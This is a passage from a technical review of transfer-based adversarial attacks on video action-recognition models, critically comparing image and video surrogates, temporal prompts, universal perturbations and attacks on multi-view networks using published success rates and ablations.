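TPN-101 was the best video surrogate. According to the supplement by Wei and colleagues, the strongest of the ten attacks on it reached a success rate of 57.7% on UCF-101 and 62.6% on Kinetics-400. The image ensemble averaged 66.6% and 73.4% on the same four targets. Many of the video-based attacks did far worse. One-step FGSM transferred from TPN-101 to the other Kinetics-400 models 59% of the time and iterated FGSM only 18%, presumably because the iterated attack overfitted to the surrogate, as it can on photographs.

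Wei and colleagues then strengthened the video-based attacks with a fine-tuning procedure that pushes a finished adversarial example's features further in the same direction. The image ensemble still outperformed them by a wide margin when the video surrogate was a non-local network or SlowFast. But the fine-tuned video attacks did better with TPN-101 as the surrogate on Kinetics-400. Wang and colleagues later re-ran two of these attacks, which succeeded 81.1% and 82.6% of the time.

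Wei and colleagues attribute the exception to motion. TPN-101, which processes video at several tempos, was the most accurate of their video models, and they think Kinetics-400 has more motion to learn from than UCF-101. An attack crafted on TPN-101 could therefore damage motion cues that an image model does not process.

This is plausible, but several of the published numbers fit it poorly:

- TPN-101 was also the best surrogate on UCF-101, where motion should matter less. FGSM succeeded 53% of the time from TPN-101, against 40% from SlowFast and 30% from the non-local network.
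- One of the ten attacks, Temporal Translation, was designed around time. On Kinetics-400 it did much worse from TPN-101 (20%) than from the other two surrogates (41% and 45%).
- The two TPNs were the easiest Kinetics-400 targets for the image ensemble, at 86% and 88%. That would be odd if they depended heavily on motion.

The DenseNet-121 result is perhaps stronger evidence against the motion explanation. It came from the unmodified attack, which ignores motion, and was less than one point below the best fine-tuned attack from TPN-101, a difference of 15 in 1,600 pairings of clip and target. If swapping one photo classifier for another nearly closes the gap, a poor choice of image surrogate may explain the exception as well as missing motion does.

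The video baselines may also be stronger than the 2021 comparison suggests. Temporal Translation, introduced in *Boosting the Transferability of Video Adversarial Examples via Temporal Translation* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2022), computes the perturbation over several time-shifted copies of the clip so that it doesn't depend on the exact timing. In the 2021 comparison, its success rate from TPN-101 is 16% on the UCF-101 targets and 20% on Kinetics-400. *Temporal Consistency Constrained Transferable Adversarial Attacks with Background Mixup for Action Recognition* (Li, Ni and Pang, 2025) reports figures for the same surrogate and target architectures that average 52% and 61% respectively. Different settings probably account for much of the gap. The image ensemble still beats the higher figures, but by 13 or 14 points instead of about 50.

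### Letting frames interact

Most successors to this attack tried to account for time, which the original ignored. Wang and colleagues added two components. The first blends randomly chosen pairs of frames and requires the same blend of their perturbations to disrupt the result, so that each frame's perturbation depends on other frames in the clip. The second pushes apart the features of neighbouring frames after the attack, with the aim of preventing a video model from recognising one continuous action. Wang and colleagues first checked that image models could measure this continuity by comparing them with TPN-101 on the similarity of neighbouring frames, and found correlations from 0.91 to 0.997.

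With the original four image models, the combined method raised the ensemble's average from 68.2% to 72.6% on UCF-101 and from 78.8% to 82.3% on Kinetics-400. The baselines come from Wang's re-run of the original attack and are slightly higher than the published figures. On one UCF-101 target, the re-run differed from the published result by nine points, so small differences on a single target mean little.

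The gain was larger for weak surrogates. VGG-16 alone rose from 36.6% to 46.7% on UCF-101 and from 56.4% to 69.5% on Kinetics-400. Averaged over the four image models, blending by itself added four to five points on each dataset. The neighbour term by itself added about three points on UCF-101 and one on Kinetics-400.

Only the neighbour term depends on frame order, since blending picks frames at random and would work much the same on a shuffled clip. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from varied gradients rather than information about motion. The neighbour term also helped least on the dataset supposed to contain more motion. All the target models used the same 3D ResNet designs as before.

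### One perturbation for every clip

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each clip. Kim, Son and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking Temporal Consistency*, instead learned a single 32-frame perturbation to add to any clip. Such a perturbation is also called "universal", but the term here refers to inputs rather than targets. The researchers learned theirs from 10,000 ImageNet photographs and an image model, without any video. For longer clips, the perturbation repeats.

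The training procedure makes a motionless pseudo-video from a photograph by adding a different frame of the perturbation to each copy of it. One part of the loss moves the image model's features for each altered copy away from those for the original photograph. The other moves the features of copies one or two frames apart away from each other. Kim and colleagues describe this as the first use of temporal information in video attacks based on image models, though Wang's neighbour term uses much the same idea.

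With ResNet-101 as the surrogate, the perturbation had an average success rate of 79.3% on Kinetics-400 and 52.0% on UCF-101. A universal version of the original image-to-video attack reached 65.9% and 30.5%. Learning the perturbation from frames of UCF-101 videos instead of photographs gave the attacker no advantage (79.2% and 51.1%).

Kim and colleagues also learned universal perturbations on video models. The one that worked best on Kinetics-400 used Temporal Translation on a SlowFast network trained on UCF-101. Excluding SlowFast targets, which share its architecture, it averaged 63% on Kinetics-400 and 32% on UCF-101, while the perturbation from ResNet-101 averaged 79% and 56% on the same targets. The image surrogate clearly did better, although the video surrogate was at a disadvantage on Kinetics-400 because it was trained on UCF-101.

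Kim and colleagues define success as the share of attacked clips that the target misclassifies. Taken literally, this includes clips the target would have misclassified without the attack, and the clean accuracy of their Kinetics-400 targets averaged only 71.4%. On that reading, a success rate of 79.3% means that the attack overturned about 71% of the correct answers. That is still high for one fixed pattern, but it isn't directly comparable with the rates in the earlier experiments.

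The perturbation does not depend on the motion in any particular clip, but it changes from frame to frame, which can disturb a model that compares frames. A constant pattern would not affect the motion part of the linear example in the previous section. Alternating between two patterns worked about as well as using 32, and shifting the sequence by up to eight frames made little difference. The perturbation therefore appears to work by adding a kind of flicker rather than by altering the motion cues for a given action. The six target architectures were again 3D ResNets, and for UCF-101 Kim and colleagues used the models that Wei's group had released.

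Other attacks train a network to produce the perturbations. *GCMA* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2023) applies this generative approach to attacks from images to videos. Training a generator takes a lot of compute, but it can then perturb a new clip without a fresh optimisation for every frame. Li and colleagues describe GCMA's objective as reducing the similarity between the features of warped clean frames and those of their attacked counterparts. They count it among the methods that treat a video as an unordered collection of images, and leave it out of their numerical comparisons. *A temporal-aware generative network for cross-modal video universal adversarial perturbation generation* (Zhang, Sun and Fang, 2026) later combined the generative approach with work on universal perturbations by using a generator to produce them.

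### A stronger video surrogate in 2025

The results described so far are several years old and favour image surrogates more often than not. The most direct challenge comes from Li and colleagues, who craft their attack using video models and include image-based attacks in their comparisons.

Li and colleagues' attack first mixes each frame with the background of a video from another category, at one-fifth strength, so a baseball clip might get a faint swimming pool. A small network learns which background confuses the models most. The attack then adjusts the pixels in ten steps while encouraging the gradients of neighbouring frames to point the same way. Wang's neighbour term does nearly the opposite. Li and colleagues argue that making neighbouring frames differ sends the attack in inconsistent directions, and removing the consistency term from their own method lowered its performance by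 roughly 7 to 12 points on UCF-101. Both papers report that their approach helps, so "using temporal information" can evidently mean contradictory things.

The average success rate was 66.3% on UCF-101 and 75.7% on Kinetics-400, against 51.5% and 68.4% for Wang's image-based attack. But the figures for Wang's attack are averages over four image models used one at a time, including the three weak ones. ResNet-101 alone, with the same attack, scored 68.8% and 79.6% in Wang's own tests, and the ensemble did better still. An attacker is free to pick the best available surrogate, so on these targets image models have at least kept up with the newer method. (The comparison runs across two papers, which used the same target architectures but may have used different clips and trained weights.)

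The 2025 attack also needs to query some of its target models during training, which a pure transfer attack does not. The network that selects backgrounds receives a "transfer reward" computed from the outputs of three models that Li and colleagues describe as black-box targets. None of the ablations removes this reward, so its contribution is unclear.

The image-based papers kept the budget at ε = 16, but Li and colleagues varied it. Across 12 pairings of video surrogate and target on UCF-101, their average success rate rose from 5% at ε = 4 to 31% at ε = 8, 66% at ε = 16 and 94% at ε = 32. They consider perturbations at ε = 32 easy for people to notice. If image surrogates follow a similar curve, the success rates in this section depend heavily on the conventional budget of 16, and halving it would make most of the successful attacks fail.

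### Transformer targets

The original study and the work of Wang and Kim targeted only 3D ResNets. Li and colleagues report results for four video transformers trained on Kinetics-400. One is TimeSformer, which appeared earlier in this report. Of the other three, Video Transformer Network (VTN) runs an image network on each frame and then applies attention over the whole video, Motionformer applies attention along paths of motion, and VideoSwin restricts attention to local neighbourhoods.

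They include two versions of the image-to-video ensemble from *Adaptive Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks from Images to Videos*, a 2024 follow-up by Wei's group. One combines the image models adaptively and the other does not. Both use a modified attack that improved on the original by two or three points in single-model tests on the 3D ResNets.

| Attack | Surrogate | VTN | TimeSformer | Motionformer | VideoSwin | Mean |
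|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Translation | TPN | 51.3% | 37.8% | 44.0% | 41.5% | 43.6% |
| Image-to-video, plain ensemble | Image models | 53.5% | 42.0% | 36.8% | 56.3% | 47.1% |
| Image-to-video, adaptive ensemble | Image models | 54.0% | 43.8% | 39.5% | 55.5% | 48.2% |
| Li and colleagues | TPN | 72.5% | 66.5% | 60.0% | 68.3% | 66.8% |

The adaptive ensemble improves on the plain one by about one point, but the image ensemble succeeds less than half the time on average, compared with 78% for the original version on the 3D ResNets. This drop of about 30 points is larger than the drops for attacks from TPN-101, which are 17 points for Temporal Translation and 7 for Li's attack. The image models were roughly level with the best video-based attack on the 3D ResNets, but are almost 20 points behind it on the transformers.

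This is the best evidence in these tests that image surrogates don't match video surrogates. But it doesn't show that the image models fail because they lack motion information, since Temporal Translation used a video surrogate and did slightly worse than the image ensemble. The attack method therefore matters at least as much as the surrogate. The transformer comparison also omits Wang's attack, which did better than the original on 3D ResNets. Its clips, made of 16 frames sampled at every fourth frame, differed from those in the 2021 tests.

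The gap between convolutional networks and transformers, rather than anything to do with time, could explain part of the drop. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on photo classifiers, crafts adversarial examples on four convolutional networks together. With the baseline attack, these succeed at least 99% of the time on the surrogates but only 32% of the time on a standard vision transformer. The rate is 65% for Swin, the image model from which VideoSwin derives, and 68% for Visformer, which mixes convolutions with attention. Motion plays no part in these differences because the benchmark uses still images. Its results for convolutional networks are all white-box, so it is unclear how much of the drop is specific to transformers, but the variation among the transformers suggests that architecture matters. VideoSwin was also the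 target most vulnerable to the image ensemble in Li's tests.

Attacks also transfer unevenly between the two families. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, attacks crafted on the convolutional Inception-v3 did much worse against a vision transformer than attacks crafted on the transformer did against Inception-v3. The four image models that Wei's group started with are all convolutional, so they may have been an especially poor choice for attacking video transformers, and an image transformer could do considerably better.

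## Ablations that test whether temporal information explains the gain

Naseer and colleagues used image transformers as surrogates and found that adding temporal prompts made their attack much stronger. They attribute the improvement to "dynamic cues", meaning information about how a scene changes over time. But the prompts also gave the attacker other advantages, and several of the paper's results suggest that these mattered more than motion.

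### How temporal prompts work

An ordinary image transformer turns each of a picture's 196 patches into a list of numbers called a token. It also adds a class token, which gathers information from the patches inside the network. A final layer uses the class token to predict the label. Feeding in the patches of all eight frames of a clip would take a lot of computation.

Naseer and colleagues avoid this by summarising the clip first:

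1. A new attention block takes the patches of all eight frames and lets them exchange information.
2. The block pools its output within each frame, which leaves one token per frame. These eight tokens are the temporal prompts.
3. The image transformer receives the prompts, the 196 patches of one randomly chosen frame, its usual class token and a second class token for video. That makes 206 tokens in all.
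4. A new output layer takes the average of the processed prompts and video class token, and gives the clip an action label.

Training changes only the attention block, the video class token and the output layer. In the larger models, these parts hold about 7.7 million of the roughly 95 million parameters. The image transformer stays frozen, so it classifies photographs almost exactly as well as before.

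The attack changes the clip's pixels to make the following quantity as large as possible:

$$L = L_{\text{video}} - \mathrm{CosSim}(c', c)$$

The first term is the adapted model's error on the correct action label. In the second, c and c′ are the processed image class tokens for the clean and the attacked clip. Maximising L therefore pushes the clip away from its correct label and its image features away from those of the clean clip. The second term needs no label and closely resembles the image-to-video attack of Wei and colleagues. Without prompts, the attack uses only this term, applied to each frame.

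### The size of the gain

Five image models served as surrogates. Three were DeiT transformers with 5, 22 and 86 million parameters, trained on labelled ImageNet photographs. The other two were DINO, which was trained on ImageNet without labels, and the image encoder of CLIP, which was trained to match images with text. DINO, CLIP and the largest DeiT (DeiT-B) share one architecture and differ only in their training.

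The main video targets were TimeSformer and a 3D ResNet. Naseer and colleagues tested each on about 1,500 clips from UCF-101, Kinetics-400, Something-Something-V2 and HMDB, a collection of about 7,000 clips in 51 action classes, with a budget of ε = 16. The most damaging attack on TimeSformer used DINO with momentum and input diversity over 20 steps. The table gives the target's accuracy after the attack, and the last column converts this into the approximate share of correct answers overturned.

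| Target and dataset | No attack | DINO without prompts | DINO with prompts | Correct answers overturned, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSformer, UCF-101 | 90.6% | 64.9% | 45.2% | 28% → 50% |
| TimeSformer, HMDB | 59.1% | 23.1% | 7.3% | 61% → 88% |
| TimeSformer, Kinetics-400 | 75.6% | 51.8% | 35.8% | 31% → 53% |
| TimeSformer, Something-Something-V2 | 45.1% | 22.6% | 15.8% | 50% → 65% |
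| 3D ResNet, UCF-101 | 79.9% | 43.5% | 32.2% | 46% → 60% |
| 3D ResNet, HMDB | 45.4% | 16.7% | 10.6% | 63% → 77% |
| 3D ResNet, Kinetics-400 | 60.5% | 27.6% | 18.3% | 54% → 70% |
| 3D ResNet, Something-Something-V2 | 26.7% | 13.7% | 12.0% | 49% → 55% |

With this attack, adding prompts lowered the target's accuracy in all 40 combinations of surrogate, target and dataset, so there is little doubt that the prompted attack is stronger.

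DINO was the best of the five even without prompts. Attacks made with DINO reduced TimeSformer's accuracy on UCF-101 to 64.9%, compared with 75.9% for DeiT-B and 78.0% for CLIP. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) similarly reports that attacks made with transformers trained without labels transfer strongly to photo classifiers with many different architectures.

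### Taking away the target's data and labels

Besides adding temporal information, the prompted attack has two advantages over the unprompted one. It trains the prompts on videos, which in the main experiments come from the target's own training set, and it uses the correct label of every clip under attack. The gain could therefore come from the temporal information, the data or the labels.

Naseer and colleagues acknowledge the access to training data and describe it as standard practice. *From Pretrain to Pain* also says that most transfer attacks on video assume knowledge of the target's dataset and labels, but calls this unrealistic where privacy or data-protection rules prevent access to the data. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) make much the same criticism of attacks on photo classifiers in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*.

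An appendix to the prompt experiments contains something close to the missing control. Naseer and colleagues trained DINO's prompts on a different dataset from the target's, then attacked without labels, using cosine similarity alone. They compare the results only with video surrogates, but combining two of their tables also allows a comparison with unprompted DINO. All figures below are for the same type of attack, with momentum and input diversity.

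| Target and dataset | No prompts, no labels | Prompts from Kinetics-400, no labels | Prompts from Something-Something-V2, no labels | Prompts from the target's own dataset, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSformer, UCF-101 | 64.9% | 63.2% | 62.9% | 45.2% |
| TimeSformer, HMDB | 23.1% | 22.9% | 21.6% | 7.3% |
| 3D ResNet, UCF-101 | 43.5% | 41.5% | 42.6% | 32.2% |
| 3D ResNet, HMDB | 16.7% | 15.8% | 16.1% | 10.6% |

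Without the target's data and labels, less than a fifth of the gain remains in any row, and almost none remains in one row. With about 1,500 clips per test, differences of one or two points may be chance. The middle columns still include the temporal prompts, so the prompts alone are not enough to explain the gain.

This doesn't prove that temporal information is useless. Prompts trained on Kinetics-400 might encode motion cues that suit Kinetics-400 but help less against a model trained on UCF-101. The control also removes data and labels together, so it can't separate their effects. A cleaner test would give the attacker the target's clips and labels but no way to compare frames, for example by training an output layer on the average of DINO's single-frame features. If that attack did as well as the prompted one, motion would explain little of the gain.

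The two middle columns also help test whether temporal information explains the gain. If it does, prompts trained on the motion-heavy Something-Something-V2 should transfer better than those trained on Kinetics-400, because they should carry more motion information. They are slightly better against TimeSformer and slightly worse against the 3D ResNet. Against a third target, I3D, they are clearly worse, reducing accuracy on UCF-101 to 18.7%, compared with 13.2% for the Kinetics-400 prompts. However, the surrogate had learned Something-Something-V2 poorly, which may explain why these prompts did not transfer better overall.

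Prompts can also improve transfer when there is no motion. In a separate experiment, Naseer and colleagues trained prompts on photographs resized to several resolutions and used them to attack eight photo classifiers. With DeiT-B as the surrogate, the average fooling rate was 93.5%, compared with 86.2% for an earlier method with the same surrogate. Resizing a photograph adds no movement, although they describe it as mimicking change over time. A simpler explanation is that training the prompts at several resolutions at once had much the same effect as input diversity.

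### Little sign of motion in the adapted models

If the prompts capture motion, the adapted models should recognise actions that depend on it. On Something-Something-V2, the five adapted models score between 11.2% and 19.9%, compared with 45.1% for TimeSformer and 48.4% for I3D in the same tests. Even the space-only version of TimeSformer that Bertasius and colleagues trained scored 36.6%, although under more favourable test conditions. On UCF-101, by contrast, the adapted models score 70% to 86%, with the best of them above the 3D ResNet.

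The gain from prompts was also smallest on Something-Something-V2, the dataset where motion matters most. Adding prompts to DINO overturned another 15% of TimeSformer's correct answers there, compared with 21% to 27% on the other datasets. For the 3D ResNet, it overturned another 6% there and 13% to 15% on the others. If the attack worked by disrupting motion, the gain should have been largest on Something-Something-V2. It is plausible that the surrogate had learned too little about this dataset to attack it well, but that would mean the large gains elsewhere came from models with little demonstrated ability to use motion.

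Naseer and colleagues also tested the adapted models on clips with the frames shuffled. DINO's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 78.4% on UCF-101 and from 17.4% to 17.1% on Something-Something-V2. Across three surrogates and four datasets, the largest drop was 1.7 points. They present this as robustness to temporal variation, but it could just as well mean that the models don't use frame order.

On some datasets, even purpose-built video models barely react to changes in timing. In *A Large-scale Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models*, Schiappa, Biyani and colleagues (2022) altered the timing of clips in five ways, including shuffling frames, reversing them and freezing some of them. On Kinetics-400, six video models kept 93% to 97% of their accuracy on average. The adapted models' similar lack of reaction there is therefore not evidence of anything specific to them.

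Something-Something-V2 is a better test because many of its actions turn into different actions when played backwards. Schiappa and colleagues found that three convolutional models kept 48% to 61% of their accuracy on it after changes to timing, while TimeSformer kept 78%. Reversing the clips did the most harm, leaving TimeSformer with 46% of its accuracy and I3D with 23%. The adapted image models lost almost no accuracy on this dataset when their frames were shuffled, but their accuracy was below 20% to begin with, so it could not have fallen far.

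A model can use some temporal information without using order. Shuffling keeps the full set of poses that a pitcher passes through, and a model might recognise a throw from the set alone. Shuffling would disrupt the motion weights in the earlier linear example because they were tied to particular frames, but real motion features could be less sensitive to order. The experiment also measures how well the surrogate recognises actions, and only indirectly how well it attacks. A direct test would craft the perturbation on shuffled frames, restore their order, and check whether the target classifies the video any more accurately.

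### What a single frame gives away

A surrogate that ignores motion can still learn a lot from the target's training clips, because much of what action-recognition models learn is about scenes and objects. *REPAIR* (2019) measures this static bias by how well a classifier performs using only ImageNet features of single frames. It then resamples the clips to make this classifier perform worse. Every action-recognition network it compared also performed worse on the resampled data.

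*Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (2019) describes the bias in 3D convolutional networks. They stay accurate on clips with the frames shuffled or the person performing the action masked out, and they may label a clip of someone playing football next to a pool "swimming". The paper tests for this with videos of mime artists, who perform actions without the usual objects or surroundings.

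Similarly, *Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning* (2022) found that models trained on one frame at a time do surprisingly well on video datasets with text. The problem also persists in action recognition. *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (2025) uses a subset of UCF-101 called UCF-Static13, whose 13 actions include baseball pitching, billiards and typing.

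Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks*, examined models' internal representations rather than their accuracy. Most of the models were biased towards static information, as were some datasets that researchers had assumed were about movement. Some individual channels encoded both static and dynamic information. An attack that damages static cues could therefore also damage some motion features, and counting wrong labels alone wouldn't show which kind of damage caused the errors.

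This research suggests another explanation for the gain. Prompts trained on UCF-101 may learn which objects and backgrounds go with which UCF-101 labels, and a TimeSformer trained on the same clips will have learned many of the same associations. An attacker who knows that a clip's label is "front crawl" can then target the water and lane ropes, which both models use as evidence for that label. Prompts trained on another dataset would learn somewhat different associations, and without labels the attacker wouldn't know which of them to target. That would explain the gain on UCF-101 and most of its disappearance in the control. None of the experiments tests this explanation directly, but it doesn't require the prompted model to detect motion.

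### Evidence that data and labels are not everything

Some results are also hard to reconcile with the rival explanation. If access to the target's data and labels were enough, a video model trained on them should be an excellent surrogate. Naseer and colleagues trained a 3D ResNet on the target's dataset and used it to attack TimeSformer, whose accuracy on UCF-101 was 74.4% under the attack. Attacks from DINO without prompts, which had seen none of the videos and used no labels, lowered it to 64.9%. On HMDB, the figures were 34.4% with the 3D ResNet and 23.1% with DINO.

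Architecture probably explains part of this, since DINO and TimeSformer are both transformers and the 3D ResNet is not. TimeSformer was also initialized with weights from an image model, which may make it more similar to DINO than video models usually are to image models.

The opposite pairing avoids that problem. With the 3D ResNet as the target, attacks from a TimeSformer surrogate reduced accuracy on UCF-101 to 41.7%, and attacks from DINO without prompts reduced it to 43.5%. On HMDB, DINO's attacks were stronger, reducing accuracy to 16.7%, compared with 18.4% for TimeSformer's. Across all four attack methods, both targets and both datasets, unprompted DINO beat the video surrogate in 11 of 16 comparisons. Naseer and colleagues compare the video surrogates only with prompted DINO, but the comparison without prompts is arguably better evidence for image models as surrogates, because the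 image model performs comparably even though the video models have the advantage in data and labels.

For video-language systems, *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs* offers a possible reason: an attack on a video encoder tends to overfit to how that encoder extracts features, while lower-level image features are more widely shared.

The same study's multi-view tests, covered in the next section, are further evidence against the rival explanation, because the prompted attacker had the target's data and labels in those tests too but gained very little.

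More prompts also made the attack stronger. On UCF-101, going from 8 to 32 prompts lowered TimeSformer's accuracy from 45.2% to 30.2% with DINO and from 55.5% to 21.5% with DeiT-B. Naseer and colleagues conclude that more temporal information gives better transfer. But each prompt summarises one frame, so a surrogate with 32 prompts also trains on 32 frames per clip and sees more objects, backgrounds and camera angles. The improvement is also uneven. With DeiT-B, going from 8 to 16 prompts lowered accuracy by about 4 points, and going from 16 to 32 lowered it by about 30.

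If the extra prompts helped by capturing motion, the attack should improve most on Something-Something-V2. It does with DINO as the surrogate, where TimeSformer's remaining accuracy falls by 47%, from 15.8% to 8.3%, the largest proportional drop of the four datasets. With DeiT-B, the proportional drop on Something-Something-V2 is the smallest of the four, which doesn't fit a temporal explanation.

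The universal perturbation of Kim and colleagues adds a temporal term without using any of the target's videos or labels, so its lead over a universal version of the original image-to-video attack is hard to attribute to access to the target's data. But Kim and colleagues also added random noise to the training photographs to prevent overfitting, a step they call "highly effective", so the overall comparison doesn't isolate the temporal term. Even if that term accounts for most of the lead, making frames flicker is different from attacking the motion that identifies a particular action.

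### When a better action recogniser is a worse surrogate

Naseer and colleagues also trained all the weights of the image model on video along with the prompts. This made the models more accurate at recognising actions but mostly worse as surrogates. Attacks from fully fine-tuned DINO left TimeSformer with 56.3% accuracy on UCF-101, compared with 45.2% when only the new parts were trained. On HMDB the figures were 13.6% and 7.3%. For DeiT-B the difference was about four points on UCF-101 and disappeared on HMDB.

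They argue that fine-tuning overwrites the original image features, so the unlabelled half of the loss has fewer of them to disrupt. They suggest that DINO is affected more because training on labels erases what it had learned without them. This is plausible, and it would mean that the attack is strong because it disrupts two different sets of features at once. One could test this by attacking the same prompted model with each half of the loss separately, but the published ablations don't include that experiment.

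This result weakens the idea that motion drives the gain. The fine-tuned models had the same prompts, clips and labels as the prompted models without fine-tuning, and far more freedom to learn how actions unfold, but they transferred no better. Access to the target's data also cannot fully explain the gain, since both versions had it. The fine-tuned models still beat unprompted ones by a clear margin on UCF-101, so the training does supply something useful.

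CLIP shows the same mismatch between accuracy and transfer. With prompts, it was the most accurate of the five surrogates on all four video datasets, reaching 86.0% on UCF-101. But its attack left TimeSformer with 73.4% accuracy on that dataset, while the attack from the smallest DeiT, which has about a seventeenth as many parameters, reduced it to 62.6%.

Naseer and colleagues blame CLIP's training on text. They show perturbations from CLIP that contain letter-like shapes, which would be more likely to confuse a model that associates pictures with words than one that doesn't. To measure the effect of this training, they compared each model's image features with CLIP's text features for the matching class name. The average cosine similarity was 0.31 for CLIP, 0.005 for DeiT-B and 0.002 for DINO.

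These numbers are weaker evidence than the pictures. CLIP's training aligns its image features with its text features. DeiT-B and DINO were trained separately from CLIP, so one would expect a cosine near zero whatever they had learned. The measurement also doesn't measure anything about the perturbations themselves. The training images are another possible cause, because DeiT and DINO were trained on ImageNet, as TimeSformer probably was before it was trained on video, while CLIP was trained on a different collection.

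The paper is also inconsistent about whether CLIP helps in an ensemble. The main text favours an ensemble of DeiT-B, DINO and CLIP, but the appendix describes it as weaker than one of three DeiTs and attributes this to CLIP's bias towards text.

CLIP can be a strong surrogate under a different objective. Xu and colleagues used it as their only surrogate for attacks on photo classifiers, and used text to specify the wrong label they wanted. Their attack adjusts a perturbation so that it moves CLIP's image features in the same direction as the step from the original class's text to the target class's text. It also applies random changes of scale, rotation and position. A single perturbation pushed up to 85% of images into the chosen class on ImageNet models, and up to 99% on models trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. These rates don't carry over to video, because the targets were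 still-image models and the attack was of a different kind, but they make it unlikely that CLIP's features are unsuitable in general. CLIP seems to be a much better surrogate when an attack uses its link between images and text than when it is treated as an ordinary image model.

### One-step attacks and the missing noise test

The choice of attack method often made more difference than the prompts. The table shows the target's remaining accuracy on UCF-101 with DINO as the surrogate.

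| Attack | TimeSformer, no prompts | TimeSformer, prompts | 3D ResNet, no prompts | 3D ResNet, prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 71.0% | 60.7% | 32.0% | 21.9% |
| Many steps (PGD) | 81.7% | 64.9% | 68.0% | 63.1% |
| Many steps, momentum | 71.3% | 47.7% | 46.0% | 39.8% |
| Many steps, momentum and input diversity | 64.9% | 45.2% | 43.5% | 32.2% |

The simplest of the four attacks, which takes a single step, worked best against the 3D ResNet. Replacing PGD with a single step lowered accuracy by 36 to 41 points, whereas adding prompts lowered it by 5 to 11. A one-step attack from DeiT-B without prompts reduced the 3D ResNet's accuracy to 25.0%, lower than the most elaborate prompted attack from DINO did. Against TimeSformer, one step still did better than PGD, but the attacks with momentum and prompts did better than either.

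A single-step attack such as FGSM can transfer better than a many-step attack. In tests on photographs, *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2022) found that the total size of the perturbation had a substantial influence on transfer, with larger perturbations transferring better. FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget, whereas a many-step attack may push a pixel up at one step and down at the next, so its total change is smaller even though the maximum is the same. Size was not the only influence, because with enough steps the iterated attack overtook FGSM even though its total change could not exceed FGSM's. The usual explanation for FGSM's advantage is that many-step attacks overfit to the surrogate, while a single step, as Xie and colleagues put it, tends to "underfit" it.

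The one-step attack without prompts also has a problem with its starting point. It is meant to reduce the cosine similarity between the attacked features and the clean ones, but at the clean frame that similarity is at its maximum of 1, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction for the step. The attack has to start from a slightly altered frame, and the direction of its only step depends partly on that arbitrary alteration. Naseer and colleagues refer to earlier work for their attack settings, so it is unclear how they handled this. A perturbation that uses the full budget at every pixel, in a partly arbitrary direction, has much in common with random noise. With this attack, the three DeiTs gave nearly identical results against the 3D ResNet (25.0% to 25.7% on UCF-101) despite their very different sizes, as one might expect if the surrogate's details hardly mattered.

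Random noise may be enough to do much of this damage. Schiappa and colleagues added several kinds of noise to clips and found that a 3D ResNet kept 61% of its accuracy on Kinetics-400, averaged over types and strengths of noise, while TimeSformer kept 84%. On UCF-101, with models first trained on Kinetics-400, the figures were 55% and 75%. The one-step attack from unprompted DeiT-B also hurt the 3D ResNet more, leaving it with 31% of its original accuracy on UCF-101, compared with 83% for TimeSformer. Naseer and colleagues conclude from their results that TimeSformer's form of attention is more robust than 3D convolution, but part of the difference may be ordinary sensitivity to noise.

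The noise in those tests didn't have to stay within a budget of 16, so the figures can't serve as a baseline. The right baseline would add or subtract 16 at random at every pixel of the same clips, but the published results don't include one. For the 3D ResNet, that baseline could considerably reduce the share of the damage credited to transfer. The comparison between prompted and unprompted attacks on TimeSformer is more reliable, because both have the same budget and number of steps. The two perturbations may still differ in total size, though, and without measuring it one can't tell how much of the gain comes from a better direction and how much from a larger change.

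## Tests on multi-view recognition and driving perception

The multi-view network MVCNN processes each view with an ordinary image network before merging the views. An attacker with a similar image network lacks only the merging step and the layers after it, so the attack's success depends largely on how well merging protects MVCNN.

### What view pooling does to an attack

The merging step, view pooling, keeps the largest value of each feature across the views. Suppose a "chair leg" feature has strengths of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in three views of a chair. The pooled value is 0.9, and an attacker who removes the feature from the first view lowers it only to 0.8. To lower it to 0.5, the attacker has to reduce the feature's strength to 0.5 or below in all three views.

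Adding false evidence is easier. If a "lamp shade" feature has strengths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, raising it to 0.9 in one view raises the pooled value from 0.2 to 0.9, whatever the other views contain. In a network that averaged its views, erasing the chair leg from one view would cut its average from 0.8 to 0.5, while the false lamp shade would reach only 0.4. Taking the maximum therefore protects better than averaging against erased features, but worse against added ones.

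Sun and Sun (2020) found in *Adversarial Attacks for Multi-view Deep Models* that changing one picture is almost never enough to fool MVCNN, although the above suggests it might be. Their MVCNN took twelve shaded pictures of each object in ModelNet40, a collection of 3D models in 40 categories, and classified 94.5% of the objects correctly. As surrogates, they fine-tuned twelve image networks, one on the pictures from each angle. They crafted adversarial pictures on these networks and passed them to MVCNN. For comparison, they also attacked MVCNN directly.

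They report the results as "fooling rates", by which they mean percentage points of accuracy lost. (This is a third meaning for a term that already had two.)

| Model used to craft the attack | Points lost, one view changed | Points lost, all twelve changed |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve single-view networks (transfer) | 0.1 to 0.4 | 28 to 31 |
| One network trained on all views joined together (transfer) | – | 8 |
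| MVCNN itself (white-box) | 0.2 to 1.0 | 62 to 63 |

Even when the attacker had full access to the target model, changing one view lowered its accuracy by about one point at most. The other eleven views still contain the evidence for the right answer, so a false feature has to outweigh all of it. The false feature also has to exceed the same feature's value in every other view, or the pooling discards it.

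The attack method may also be partly responsible. If a feature has strength 0.3 in the attacked view and 0.6 in another, a small increase in the first doesn't change the maximum, so the feature's gradient with respect to the attacked view is zero. An attack that follows the gradient therefore can't detect that a larger increase would work. With twelve views, each supplies the maximum for only about a twelfth of the features on average. An attack with a different objective might therefore do more damage through a single view than was measured here.

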